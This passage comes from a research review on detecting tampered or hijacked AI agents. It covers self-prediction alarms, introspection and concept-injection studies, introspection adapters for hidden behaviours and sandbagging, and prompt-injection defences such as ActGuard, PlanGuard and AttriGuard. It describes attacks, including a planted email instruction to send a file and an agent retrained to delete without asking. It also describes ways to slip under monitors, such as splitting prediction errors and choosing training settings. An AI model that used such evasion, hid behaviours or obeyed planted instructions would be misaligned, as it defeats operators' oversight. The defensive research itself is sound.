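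Weckauff and colleagues changed how a model described itself with only 600 training examples, which showed an assistant claiming to be conscious and had nothing to do with harmful advice. A model trained on these examples and then on bad advice rated itself as more misaligned than a model trained on the bad advice alone, but gave harmful answers at almost the same rate. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that fine-tuning a model on statements about what it is changed the preferences it expressed about being modified, replaced or copied, although the paper did not test whether the model's behaviour also changed. Harmless training data could have similar effects and cause false alarms in a monitor that tracks only an agent's answers about itself.

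An attacker who has lowered the shared-drive agent's confirmation rate to 60% must also choose what rate the agent predicts. If it predicts 60%, the prediction matches its behaviour and an alarm based on the gap between them does not trigger, but the prediction has fallen 30 points since the baseline period. If it predicts 90%, the prediction is unchanged but is 30 points above the actual rate. By the equation above, no single prediction can make both differences zero while the behaviour is 30 points away from the stored prediction. Predicting 75% splits the evidence into two differences of 15 points, which might each fall below an alarm threshold.

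This protection works only if the operator uses the same answer for both comparisons. Otherwise, the attacker could train the agent to answer differently depending on how the question comes up. The log of behaviour and the stored prediction must also be out of the attacker's reach. But an operator who has both can compare them directly and get the whole 30 points without asking the agent anything. Against this attacker, the current self-prediction therefore adds nothing in situations that the stored predictions cover.

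The agent's predictions of its own behaviour could add information only in new situations, where no stored prediction exists, and there the attacker has the advantage. If the operator asks about an unfamiliar kind of folder, the altered agent can say it would ask for confirmation before deleting it. The operator has no earlier answer to compare with this one, and will learn that it is false only when the agent deletes such a folder without asking.

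An attacker who retrains the agent's self-description risks disturbing conduct they wanted to leave alone, which fixed external tests might detect. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiment, training models to make particular statements about themselves shifted their behaviour by 4 to 27 points. An attacker without access to the weights could avoid this risk by adding a line to the agent's memory telling it to claim that it always asks. This would leave the weights unchanged, but questioning the agent again in a clean context would reveal that the claim was false.

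### The missing experiment

None of these experiments measured how often an alarm based on current self-predictions would detect a change, or how often it would go off when nothing had changed. Binder and colleagues had the original model, the retrained one and a set of prompts on which the behaviour had changed. They could have obtained a true before-and-after error by scoring the original model on those prompts, but this would not have measured false alarms, because it would have left out everything that did not change.

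A full test would need one agent, one fixed set of questions and one scale for predictions and behaviour. It could run as follows:

1. Run many copies of the unaltered agent on realistic work, ask each one the questions at regular intervals, and set the alarm threshold from the errors.
2. Run further unaltered copies and count the false alarms. If 300 copies raise none, the researchers can be about 95% confident that the false alarm rate for a run of that length is below 1%.
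3. Alter other copies in known ways. Some should ask for confirmation slightly less often and some much less often, and others should have a poisoned memory, a rare trigger or a retrained self-description.
4. Give some copies an ordinary update that leaves the confirmation rate as it was.
5. On the same tasks, compare the current gap with the change in the agent's answers, the error of a stored prediction and the error of an outside predictor, with every alarm set to the same false alarm rate.

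Ordinary updates matter as much as attacks. If extra training weakens self-prediction in general, as it did when Binder and colleagues trained on more examples, the error could grow after every update. The operator would then learn from the alarm that someone had retrained the agent, which they usually know already, but not whether the agent still asks before deleting files.

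## Can a model notice or report tampering directly?

An operator could also ask the agent outright whether someone has tampered with it. Researchers have tested parts of this idea. Some altered a model's words, reasoning or internal activity while it was replying, and others retrained a model and then tried to get it to describe what it had learned.

### Swapping words as the model writes

The probabilities that a language model calculates for each token are small predictions about its own text. The surprisal of token xₜ is its negative log probability, given the tokens before it:

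sₜ = −ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Surprisal is a prediction error that the operator can measure without asking the model for a prediction. The operator can also calculate its normal level. If the model samples each token from its own probabilities, the expected surprisal at each step is the entropy of those probabilities, −Σ p(x) ln p(x).

That stops being true if someone replaces a token after the model has chosen it. Suppose the shared-drive agent gives a probability of 0.9 to the word that starts a confirmation request and one in a million to the word that starts a delete command. If an attacker's software swaps the first for the second, the surprisal rises from 0.11 to 13.8.

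The *Sleight of Word Benchmark* measures what a model does after a swap like this. The model answers a simple factual question, and software replaces every "the" in its answer with an unrelated word, such as "scarf", as soon as the model writes it. The model then has to continue from the altered text. Each of 19 open models went through 10,100 trials, one for each combination of 100 questions and 101 replacement words.

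Average surprisal over the eight tokens after a swap was 0.06 to 0.54 nats (natural-log units) higher than in an untouched answer to the same question, depending on the model. This means the typical probability of the model's chosen token fell by about 6% to 42%.

These figures leave out the swapped-in word itself. The models always wrote their most probable next token, so the rise means they were less sure how to continue, not that they wrote something they had predicted they wouldn't. Some of the rise may not come from the tampering, because the comparison is with the whole untouched answer, and the word after "the" is usually a noun or an adjective, which is harder to predict than the average word. An operator looking for swapped words would do better to score the swapped-in word too.

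Three of the 19 tested language models then judged the altered replies by majority vote. A reply could get more than one label.

| Reaction | Share of altered replies, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Became incoherent or repetitive, or fixated on the odd word | 62–97% |
| Still gave the correct answer | 12–48% |
| Remarked that a word was out of place | 1–46% |
| Stated that a word had been substituted | 0–1.3% |

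Across all models, fewer than one reply in a thousand stated that a word had been substituted. Models that commented on the odd word usually gave an innocent explanation. One claimed it had been trying to be playful, one apologised for a slip it had not made, and another blamed a typo in the user's question. The software also swapped "the" in these comments, which may have made the substitution harder to identify.

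The models whose surprisal rose most were not the ones that remarked on the odd word most often. gpt-oss-20B had the largest rise, 0.54 nats, but remarked on the word in only 13% of replies. Qwen2.5-14B had a rise of 0.18 nats and remarked on it in 46%. The judges saw only altered replies, so the benchmark gives no false alarm rate for either signal.

Surprisal can reveal tampering with the text a model has written, but it is much less useful against other kinds of tampering. A retrained agent may give a high probability to deleting without asking, because that is now what it does. An agent that has read a planted instruction also writes the delete command itself.

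### Editing a model's reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an attacker could edit that reasoning too. In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether four open models could detect such edits on science, general knowledge and mathematics questions. They altered the reasoning in half of the trials, so a model that guessed would be right 50% of the time.

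The models did no better than guessing unless they were warned that their reasoning might have been edited. Even then they did only slightly better, and often not by enough to rule out chance. On two of the three question sets, most results were not significantly above 50% even when the researchers had deleted the second half of the reasoning. This is too weak to use as an alarm. A model that was right 60% of the time on both altered and unaltered reasoning would raise a false alarm in 40% of ordinary runs.

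The models did better at finding irrelevant steps. When told that someone had inserted one, they found it in 42.5–89.5% of the general knowledge questions, but they almost never located a step that had been reworded or removed. An attacker would probably avoid irrelevant steps and could instead insert a line that fits the shared-drive agent's task, such as "the user has already confirmed this deletion".

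The models also detected edits to other models' reasoning about as well as edits to their own. Napa and colleagues conclude that the models were using a general ability to spot faulty reasoning. An operator could therefore have a separate model check the reasoning instead.

### Concept injection

Researchers can also alter a model's internal activity, the numbers that its layers calculate as it processes text. In concept injection, they add a pattern that stands for a known idea and ask the model whether it detects anything. Lindsey ran the main experiment on Anthropic's Claude models as follows:

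1. Ask the model to talk about a word, such as "dust", and record its internal activity just before it replies. Subtract the average activity for other words. What remains is the pattern for "dust".
2. In a new conversation, tell the model that researchers can inject thoughts into its activity and will do so on some trials. Ask whether it detects one.
3. Add the pattern at one layer while the model answers.
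4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, reports an injected thought and names the right concept, with the report coming before any mention of the concept.

The order matters in the last step because a model that starts talking about dust for no reason could work out from its own words that something is wrong.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, succeeded in about 20% of trials at the most favourable layer and strength. When the pattern was too weak, the model usually reported nothing. When it was too strong, the model rambled about the concept or wrote garbled text. An operator can't count on an attacker choosing the strength that is easiest to detect.

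None of the Claude models in public use reported an injection in 100 trials where nothing was injected, but that result is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to about 3%. If the shared-drive agent answered the question before each of its 200 weekly deletions, a 3% rate would mean about six false alarms a week.

The result also depends on the question. Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" without explaining the experiment. It answered yes 20% of the time with no injection and 42% of the time with one, and its answer appeared to reflect the injected concept in only 2 of 50 injection trials. An operator who doesn't know what kind of tampering to ask about would have to ask a similarly general question.

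In another experiment, Lindsey forced a model to answer with an unrelated word and then asked whether it had meant to say it. Models usually called the word an accident. But if Lindsey had also injected the matching concept before that word, Opus 4.1 was more likely to say it had meant the word, and sometimes made up a reason for it. An attacker who can inject concepts could therefore get the model to say it intended an output that was tampered with.

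Training can make detection much more reliable. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Rivera and Africa fine-tuned models to detect up to 95.5% of injected concepts that had not appeared in training, with no false positives. Few attackers would tamper this way, though, because editing a memory file is far easier than altering a network while it runs.

### Tampering or just an odd request?

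A model might say yes when asked about an injection because its state is unusual, even if it has no information about the cause. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that Lindsey's trials cannot distinguish detecting an unusual state from detecting an injection, because the model's state was unusual only when someone had injected something.

The researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. These prompts could put the model in an unusual state without anyone directly altering its internal activity. The researchers had to use open models because they could not access Claude's internals.

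When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they detected some injections and gave very few false positives, as in Lindsey's results. But both labelled many of the odd prompts as injections. When the researchers added "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, Llama performed near chance and chose injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

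Singh and colleagues conclude only that this test cannot demonstrate introspection, not that models lack it. An alarm doesn't need introspection, since detecting that something is unusual could be enough to start an investigation. But the operator then can't tell tampering from distribution shift. The shared-drive agent, for example, might report interference when it gets an unusual but legitimate request.

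The reports are also unreliable descriptions of what happened. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) repeated the injection experiment on a Qwen and a Llama model with 821 concepts. Both models often detected an injection but named the wrong concept, commonly "apple". There were no false positives in 30 control trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, but with so few trials, the true false-positive rates could be as high as 10% and 6%.

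### Introspection adapters

An operator worried about retraining instead needs a report of what the model has learned. Models rarely report this unprompted, and an attacker can train them not to. *Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small add-on to get models to report it.

They start with a base model M and fine-tune many copies of it, each with a known implanted behaviour bᵢ. One copy plays down fire risks, for example, and another adds errors when a user asks it to fix spelling. If Δᵢ is the change that fine-tuning makes to copy i, that copy is M + Δᵢ. They then train a single set of extra weights A, the introspection adapter, across all the copies, so that

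M + Δᵢ + A, when asked about its behaviour, describes bᵢ

A further round of training rewards accurate descriptions over invented ones. Researchers can attach the finished adapter to any other model fine-tuned from the same base, including one whose behaviour is unknown.

Their main test used 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as subtly promoting Russia's interests. All 56 had also been trained not to confess. With the adapter attached, 50 of them described their hidden behaviour correctly at least some of the time.

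Being right "at least some of the time" is a weak standard, because an operator who doesn't know the truth has to pick the right description out of the wrong ones. In a more realistic test, an AI agent used the adapter to investigate each model and submitted ten guesses. One of the ten was right in 59% of investigations, compared with 53% for the next-best tool.

The adapter also worked on attacks unlike anything in its training. Shenoy and colleagues built nine models that answered harmful requests only when the requests were encrypted. A program condensed the adapter's answers about each model into five guesses, and for seven of the nine models at least one guess identified the behaviour. This attack is hard to find by reading the models' training data because the harmful examples are encrypted.

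False positives are the main weakness. The adapter tends to describe the behaviours it was trained on even when it is attached to a model that lacks them, and this was especially common with the unmodified base model. That case matters most for an alarm, because the model hasn't changed.

In a test on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, two models that sandbagged claimed some form of it in 33.0% of their answers with the adapter attached, compared with 15.8% for similar models that did not sandbag. One such answer therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is sandbagging, for example raising an operator's estimate from 1% to about 2%.

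An operator could reduce this problem by first attaching the adapter to the trusted version and storing its answers, as with a stored prediction. The operator could then disregard any false claim that appears both before and after a suspected change. Neither this study nor the one that followed it tested this comparison, and an ordinary update might also change the false claims.

### The same adapters on other models

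Kutsyk and Zieliński tested the method on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, seven each with a distinct hidden behaviour and one control with none. They asked each model 100 questions about itself, five times each, and counted a question as a hit if at least one of the five answers was right. This scoring is generous, since a model whose answers each had an independent 20% chance of being right would have a hit rate of 0.67.

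The introspection adapter's hit rate was 1.00 for a model that worked French phrases into its English replies and 0.00 for one that switched to French entirely. For the second model, at least 99% of the answers confidently described a behaviour the model did not have.

The control's training had reinforced only one trait, a tendency to give thorough answers, and an answer counted as correct if it mentioned that trait. The adapter lowered the control's hit rate from 0.55 to 0.36 because it replaced many correct answers with invented quirks.

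The hit rate also depended on the fine-tuning settings. It fell from 1.00 to 0.10 when Kutsyk and Zieliński used different settings to teach a model to insert French phrases. An attacker might therefore escape detection by choosing different settings, even without knowing that the operator uses an adapter.

Their own method, the task-specific self-report, trains a new add-on for each model under investigation. At each of several layers, they measure the model's average internal activity h on N examples Pᵢ from its fine-tuning data and on N ordinary prompts Nᵢ, and take the difference:

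v = (1/N) Σ [h(Pᵢ) − h(Nᵢ)]

This difference v should represent what the model learned. The add-on is then trained to keep v active while the model answers questions about itself. A second constraint keeps the answers in coherent English, because otherwise a model that has learned to switch to French may answer in French instead of describing this behaviour.

| | Introspection adapter | Task-specific self-report |
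|---|---|---|
| Average hit rate | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Hit rate on the control | 0.36 | 0.72 |
| Answers describing a behaviour the model did not have | 59% | 29% |
| Needs the model's fine-tuning data | No | Yes |

The task-specific method had a hit rate above 0.10 for every model, but it needs the training data (last row), which an attacker who has secretly retrained an agent will not hand over. The method suits an operator who fine-tuned the agent on data from elsewhere and wants to know whether someone poisoned that data.

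Reports from both methods often describe the behaviour correctly but give a made-up condition for when it occurs, which may be what the operator most needs to know. An operator might learn that the shared-drive agent sometimes deletes without asking, then spend a week testing the wrong kind of folder because the report named the wrong condition.

### Who can read the signals

Word swaps shifted the models' probabilities in every case, but the models almost never reported a substitution in their answers. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap after concept injection and traced where in the network the information was lost.

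Researchers injected a concept into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B during one turn of a conversation, stopped the injection, and asked the model about it in the next turn. The probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one, so the model's answers were useless for detecting the injection. The researchers then converted each layer's activity into word probabilities, as if that layer were the last. After an injection, the probability of "yes" approached 100% near layer 60 of 64, then dropped sharply over the last two or three layers.

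Some of this signal may arise because the injection disturbs the model's answers in general. The injection also changed answers to unrelated questions that the model often got wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids. With several of the prompts, it changed these answers more than the answers about injection.

The model's answers reflected more of the signal when the prompt included a document explaining how it might detect an injection. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and only 0.8% without. But the same document lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. An operator would have to test the wording on each model, using known injections, before relying on that model's answers.

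Operators can read some of these signals more easily than others.

| Signal | What it takes to read it | Who can usually do so |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to direct questions | Access to the agent | Any operator |
| Surprisal | The weights, or a provider that returns token probabilities | Operators of open models and some customers of closed ones |
| Activity in the middle layers | The weights, and software to record the activity | Operators of open models, and developers of closed ones |
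| Introspection adapter | The weights, and an adapter trained on many altered copies of the same base model | The same, if someone has trained an adapter |
| Task-specific self-report | The weights and the fine-tuning data | Whoever fine-tuned the model |

An operator who rents a closed model may have only the first signal, which is the least reliable. Restricted access also limits research. Napa and colleagues expected the leading closed models to be the best at detecting edits to their reasoning, but could not test them because the providers do not let customers write part of the reasoning. Their developers would have to run such tests and publish the results.

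## Can an agent's forecast of its next step expose a hijacked task?

An agent that uses tools can also predict, at every step, which tool it will use next. Its next action shows whether it was right, so the operator doesn't have to wait until the task ends, as they would with a forecast of overall success.

*ActGuard* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) is a defence against prompt injection built around such forecasts. It appears to be the closest working use of behavioural prediction error in a language agent, although it checks for planted text within a single task rather than tracking drift over weeks.

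### Comparing each action with the last forecast

At step t, the agent gives an action and a forecast in the same reply. The action is aₜ = (fₜ, θₜ), where fₜ is the name of a tool and θₜ its arguments, such as a recipient or a file path. The forecast Fₜ₊₁ names one to three tools the agent may plausibly use next. It leaves out their arguments because these depend heavily on what the current action returns.

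Before an action runs, ActGuard checks whether fₜ is in Fₜ, the forecast from the previous step. If it isn't, ActGuard does the following:

1. It splits everything the tools have returned so far into short passages and retrieves the five most relevant to the proposed action.
2. It scores each passage by how much it favours the chosen tool over the forecast one.
3. It sends passages with a positive score, along with their neighbours, to a verifier. This is a separate model that judges whether they contain planted instructions.
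4. If the verifier finds none, the action runs. Otherwise ActGuard masks only the planted passages, has the agent choose again and audits the new choice. It allows two such repairs per action.

If the tool matches the forecast, ActGuard still checks the arguments, because a call to the expected tool can specify the wrong recipient. It retrieves the five passages most relevant to the arguments and sends them to the verifier. The forecast therefore affects only how ActGuard searches for evidence, not whether an action may run.

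The score in step 2 compares two tools. Let c be the chosen tool, r the most probable tool in the forecast, H the full history and H∖s the same history with passage s masked. Then

Δ(s) = ln [P(c | H) / P(c | H∖s)] − ln [P(r | H) / P(r | H∖s)]

ActGuard also divides each term by the number of tokens in the tool's name. By default, it takes the probabilities from a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B, even if the agent runs on a different model. The score therefore shows which passages would influence Llama, and these may not be the ones that influenced the agent.

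### An email with a planted instruction

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the day's emails.

1. The agent opens the first email and forecasts "read" or "summarise". It has not yet seen what the email contains.
2. The email includes an instruction to send a file to a stranger. The agent proposes "send file", which is not in its forecast.
3. ActGuard scores the passages. With the planted one in view, "send file" might have a probability of 0.60 and "summarise" 0.20. With it masked, they might have 0.02 and 0.80. Ignoring the lengths of the names, Δ = ln 30 − ln 0.25 ≈ 4.8. A passage about lunch would score close to 0.
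4. The verifier reads the planted passage alongside the user's request and judges it to be an injection. ActGuard masks it and leaves the rest of the email in place.
5. The agent chooses again and proposes "summarise". This matches the forecast, so ActGuard checks the arguments and lets the action run.

### Attacks, completed tasks and false alarms

Wang and colleagues tested ActGuard on two sets of simulated tasks. AgentDojo covers banking, travel, workplace chat and office work. AgentDyn has longer tasks, some of which require the agent to follow legitimate instructions from third parties. Each cell in the table gives the figure without a defence, then with ActGuard.

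| Agent's model and test | Successful attacks | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDyn | 51.1% → 2.1% | 35.4% → 47.5% | 46.7% → 48.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, AgentDyn | 14.1% → 2.3% | 7.7% → 26.1% | 5.0% → 26.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, AgentDyn | 5.4% → 0% | 67.7% → 57.5% | 70.0% → 60.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, AgentDojo | 33.9% → 0.4% | 36.6% → 59.9% | 67.0% → 68.0% |

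With the defence, DeepSeek completed six fewer of the 60 unattacked tasks. Some of the gains elsewhere may not come from forecasting. ActGuard's prompt also tells the agent to ignore outside instructions that change its goals and to keep working until the task is complete, which could help explain Gemini's jump from 5%. Wang and colleagues do not report a test of the prompt alone.

One ActGuard experiment comes close to isolating the effect of the forecast. On AgentDyn's everyday tasks, 80% of attacks on the undefended GPT-4o-mini agent succeeded. With the argument check removed, so that ActGuard's verifier looked for planted text only after an unexpected tool call, 24.5% succeeded. With the check restored, 3% did. Forecasts of tool names, backed by the verifier, therefore stopped most attacks, but it is unclear how much the forecasts contributed because no version ran the same verifier without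 them.

The forecasts would make a poor alarm by themselves. Depending on the model, they covered 59–72% of the agent's next steps when there was no attack. At GPT-4o-mini's rate of 66%, a harmless task with ten forecasts would have at least one mismatch about 98% of the time, if misses are independent. Coverage was only 3 to 5 points lower under attack, perhaps partly because most steps in an attacked task are ordinary, so an operator who counted mismatches would barely see a difference.

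So the verifier has to distinguish attacks from ordinary changes of plan. GPT-5-mini caught 97% of the planted passages it examined, and about one in eight of the passages it flagged was harmless. With GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, nearly a third of the flagged passages were harmless, and the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 47.5% to 24.0%, because masking a harmless passage can remove information the agent needs. Wang and colleagues do not report how often an unattacked task triggers at least one false alarm.

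ActGuard increased token use by about 26% and roughly doubled the time per task, from 54 to 106 seconds. Most of the delay came from calculating the scores.

### Before and after the planted text

The forecast helped in the email example because the agent made it before seeing the email. The planted text could change the action but not the forecast, so the action no longer matched the forecast. A self-report made afterwards comes from the same context as the action. If the text has convinced the agent that sending the file is part of its job, the agent may well say so. *AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) rejects self-explanation as a defence for this reason, warning that a compromised agent can invent a justification for its actions.

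Even after a model has read an injected instruction, its report of what it intends to do can still be useful. Kang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis*, made models list the instructions they intended to follow in their written reasoning. Software then traced each instruction to its source and masked any that came from untrusted material. For Qwen3-32B on AgentDojo, the method cut the success rate of the strongest attack they tried from 72.3% to 9.2%, with no false alarms on unattacked tasks.

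But the lists were incomplete. Under that attack, the agent carried out 30.2% of the instructions in the test, and more than a third of those (10.9% of the total) were missing from its list. The count appears to include users' own instructions as well as planted ones, so the 10.9% is not the share of attacks missed.

The operator may also ask for a forecast before the agent has decided what to do. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, replayed agents up to the moment they read a planted instruction, then reran each one several times from that point. When Qwen3-8B acted without written reasoning, 91% of the variation in whether it obeyed was already fixed at that point, compared with 62% when it reasoned in writing. An agent asked right after reading the instruction could therefore give a sincere forecast that turns out to be wrong.

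Reading the agent's reasoning does not always expose a hijacked task. In one run, the planted text contained an instruction to change a password. Halfway through its reasoning, the agent had not mentioned a password or the planted text, but it later changed the password. It also changed the password in all four reruns from that point. Six monitors that read the reasoning rated the risk near zero.

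Running the agent forward worked better. Jia and colleagues ran four simulated continuations from the same point and had a judge model examine the tools called in each. In the password case, the judge model predicted with near certainty that the agent would obey. This method predicts the agent's behaviour without a self-report, but each check requires four extra runs and four judgements. Continuations of more than one turn also need a safe copy of the agent's environment, so that the simulated actions have no real effects.

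Planted text can influence an agent's next-step forecasts once the agent has read it. Suppose the email agent reads the planted instruction but opens another email before sending the file. The instruction is then already in context when the agent makes its next forecast. If it forecasts "send file", the later action will match the forecast. ActGuard prompts the agent not to forecast tools that serve only an unrelated goal found in outside content, but this depends on the agent recognising the goal as unrelated.

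Such delays are common. According to Jia and colleagues, when Qwen3-8B obeyed planted text without written reasoning, it acted in the same step in 66% of cases in workplace chat tasks but only 29% in banking tasks. In the remaining cases, an agent that made forecasts would have made at least one after reading the planted text. This may partly explain why ActGuard did so much worse without its argument check, which applies even when the forecast matches.

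### Keeping the prediction away from the text

An operator could avoid the problem by keeping a forecast made before the agent read anything, but that forecast soon goes out of date. Wang and colleagues also tested whole-task plans written at the start, which matched what the agent did in only 10–16% of unattacked cases and in none under attack. Comparing these plans with next-step forecasts is probably harsh on the plans, since a whole plan has many more chances to be wrong.

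Gong and Deng (2026), in *PlanGuard*, nevertheless rely on a plan made at the start. A separate planner sees only the user's request and the list of tools, and writes a set of permitted actions with their arguments. PlanGuard then compares each action the agent proposes with this set:

- If the tool and arguments both match, the action runs.
- If the tool is not in the set, PlanGuard blocks the action.
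- If the tool is in the set but the arguments differ, a verifier model decides whether the difference is harmless, such as "last_week" written as "lastweek".

The request to summarise emails would give the planner no reason to include "send file". PlanGuard would block that action no matter how many steps after the planted email the agent attempted it, because the planner never receives the email.

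Gong and Deng tested this on 1,054 attacks, using a DeepSeek-V3.2 agent they had told to obey any command found in a tool's output. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 72.8% to 0%, and the false alarm rate was 1.49%. Without the verifier, the false alarm rate was 27% on one part of the test and 38% on the other, so most mismatches in harmless runs were differences in wording.

The test suits this design because it uses 17 tools for users' tasks and 62 for attackers' goals, so a planted action will often need a tool that the plan lacks. PlanGuard adds one model call for the plan and another whenever the verifier has to judge a difference. Gong and Deng do not report the time or cost of these calls, or any task completion rates.

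A plan also lacks any detail that the request leaves to outside material. If the user writes "Pay the bill in the email", the planner can predict a payment but not the correct amount or account.

AttriGuard makes a new prediction at every step by running the agent again on toned-down text. When the agent proposes a tool call, AttriGuard holds it back while a second model rewrites the newest outside text to make it less commanding. The second model turns structured data into plain sentences and direct orders into reports, so "You should send the report" becomes "The text states that the report should be sent". The same agent then chooses again, with its original action history but the rewritten text. If this shadow run does not propose an equivalent action, AttriGuard blocks the original one and reminds the agent of the user's task.

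Two free runs of an agent can take different actions for harmless reasons. Keeping the history of actions the same makes it more likely that a difference in the next action comes from the rewriting. A judge model also allows small differences in arguments, much as PlanGuard's verifier does.

In the email example, the agent in the shadow run would read that the email contains a request for a file. It would probably carry on summarising, and AttriGuard would block the file transfer. The agent's choice in the shadow run serves as the prediction, so the agent does not have to describe itself.

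He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models on AgentDojo, and it stopped all four standard attacks on every model. With no attack, AttriGuard raised the share of tasks completed from 57.6% to 67.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash but lowered it from 59.8% to 54.4% for Llama 3.3 70B. CaMeL, an earlier defence that plans without seeing outside data, also stopped every attack, but Gemini completed only 38% of tasks with it and Llama only 37%. AttriGuard roughly tripled the time per task, to 32 seconds for Gemini and 41 for Llama.

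Unlike PlanGuard's planner, the shadow run still receives the planted text in some form, so its result depends on how that text is rewritten. In a test on GPT-4.1-mini, 12.2% of attacks succeeded when AttriGuard only flattened structured data, and none succeeded when it also reworded orders as reports. Even with stronger rewriting, attackers who knew the defence and could make 200 attempts per case succeeded in 6.6% of cases against Gemini and 9.8% against Llama. The other defences tested in this way failed in 25–82% of cases.

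### When the surprise is legitimate

New information should often change an agent's plan. An agent asked to hand in a user's homework may read on the course page that students must email the file to their teacher. Sending the email is then the right step, even if the agent didn't forecast it.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of an attack. Suppose every hijacked step produces a mismatch and, as with GPT-4o-mini's forecasts, about 34% of ordinary steps do too. A mismatch would about triple the odds of a hijack. If one step in 1,000 is hijacked, the probability of a hijack after a mismatch is still only about 0.3%.

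The three defences would treat the homework email differently. ActGuard would search for planted text, and its verifier has instructions to accept ordinary steps that the user's task needs. PlanGuard would block the email unless the planner had included it in its plan. AttriGuard's rewriting is meant to keep facts, so its shadow run would still have the information about where students send their homework and could reach the same decision as the agent.

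AttriGuard's false alarms seem to come more from chance differences between the two runs, which are more likely to arise in long tasks. With AttriGuard, Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20% fewer of the unattacked travel tasks, which can take up to 18 tool calls. He et al. suggest asking the user to confirm a suspicious action instead of blocking it, so that a false alarm would do much less harm.

None of these comparisons can help much when a user gives outside material full authority, for example by asking an agent to complete every item on a to-do list that other people can edit. The tests by He and colleagues left out such cases. Kang and colleagues argue that the user should have to mark the material as trusted.

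### Changes that leave the forecast correct

ActGuard and AttriGuard both assume the attacker can plant text but cannot alter the model or its system prompt. If someone retrained the shared-drive agent to delete files without asking, it could forecast "delete file" and then delete the file, with no mismatch. AttriGuard's shadow run would use the same altered weights and probably make the same choice. A changed system prompt would affect both methods in the same way.

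ActGuard would usually let a retrained agent's action run even after a mismatch, because the verifier would find no planted text to explain it. An operator worried about drift could log these unexplained mismatches and compare their frequency with a baseline period. This might reveal a change, but Wang and colleagues did not test it.

PlanGuard could detect some altered agents if its planner ran on a separate, trusted model, which would make the planner an outside predictor. In Gong and Deng's tests, the agent and the planner used the same model, so a change to that model's weights would have affected both. A trusted planner would still permit a deletion the user had asked for, even if the agent didn't confirm it first.

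Forecasts of tool names also miss changes in how often an agent does something. Suppose the shared-drive agent always forecasts that its next step will be either "ask user" or "delete file". Either action matches the forecast, so its confirmation rate could fall from 90% to 60% without a mismatch. The forecasts can also miss slow drift, because the agent makes a new one at every step and they can drift along with its behaviour.

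A poisoned memory may escape ActGuard too, if the agent reads it before making its first forecast. PlanGuard's planner does not see the memory, so PlanGuard could still expose an action that needs an unplanned tool. But if the poisoned memory only makes the agent write a misleading summary, the agent uses the expected tools, and all three defences would probably miss the attack.

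## How can unreliable predictions still give a usable alarm?

ActGuard's forecasts missed about a third of an agent's ordinary steps, so a single mismatch was weak evidence of an attack. An operator who has watched hundreds of cases can instead check whether mismatches have become more common. The error rate doesn't have to be low for this to work, but it must stay stable when nothing has changed.

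After finishing its programming tasks, Gemini 3 Pro, for example, predicted that it had solved 77% of them, but it had solved 22%. An operator would record this 55-point error as normal for that agent. If the agent still predicts 77% later but solves only 12%, the error rises to 65 points, and only the 10-point increase counts as evidence of a change. A fall to 45 points would also need explaining, because the agent may have become less confident or started solving more tasks.

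The operator should therefore keep the sign of the error. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) measured how much discarding it delays an alarm. They trained models to predict quality ratings for white wines, then switched the test data to red wines. For one type of model, the alarm took a median of 68 red wines to detect the switch with signed errors and 221 with absolute errors.

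For an alarm to work, the agent's prediction error must be stable while its behaviour is stable, and must also change when its behaviour changes. If the shared-drive agent tossed a coin to predict whether it would ask before a deletion, it would be wrong half of the time whether it asked before 90% of deletions or 60%, so a fall from 90% to 60% would not show up in its error rate.

### Betting that the error has risen

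The simplest test counts each case as a match or a mismatch. Let q₀ be the mismatch rate in the baseline period, and q₁ a higher rate that the operator wants to detect. The operator starts with an imaginary capital of 1 and multiplies it after every case by

- q₁/q₀ if the prediction was wrong
- (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) if the prediction was right.

Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if the change has happened divided by its probability if it hasn't. If q₀ is 50% and q₁ is 60%, a mismatch multiplies the capital by 1.2 and a match multiplies it by 0.8. The alarm goes off when the capital reaches 1/α, where α is the false alarm rate the operator will accept. For α = 0.01, the threshold is 100.

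While nothing has changed, the average multiplier is

q₀ × q₁/q₀ + (1 − q₀) × (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) = q₁ + (1 − q₁) = 1

The operator is therefore betting on a change at fair odds, so the capital does not grow on average. Ville's inequality implies that a gambler who starts with 1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. If the chance were higher, the gambler could stop at 100 and come out ahead on average, which is impossible in fair games.

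This test is anytime-valid, so the operator can check it after every case, for years, and the total probability of ever raising a false alarm stays at or below 1%. Many other statistical tests are valid only for a number of cases fixed in advance.

After a change, the capital tends to grow. Its logarithm rises on average by

KL(q₁, q₀) = q₁ ln(q₁/q₀) + (1 − q₁) ln((1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀))

per case. This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly data from the new rate can be told apart from data from the old one. The alarm needs the logarithm to reach ln(1/α), so

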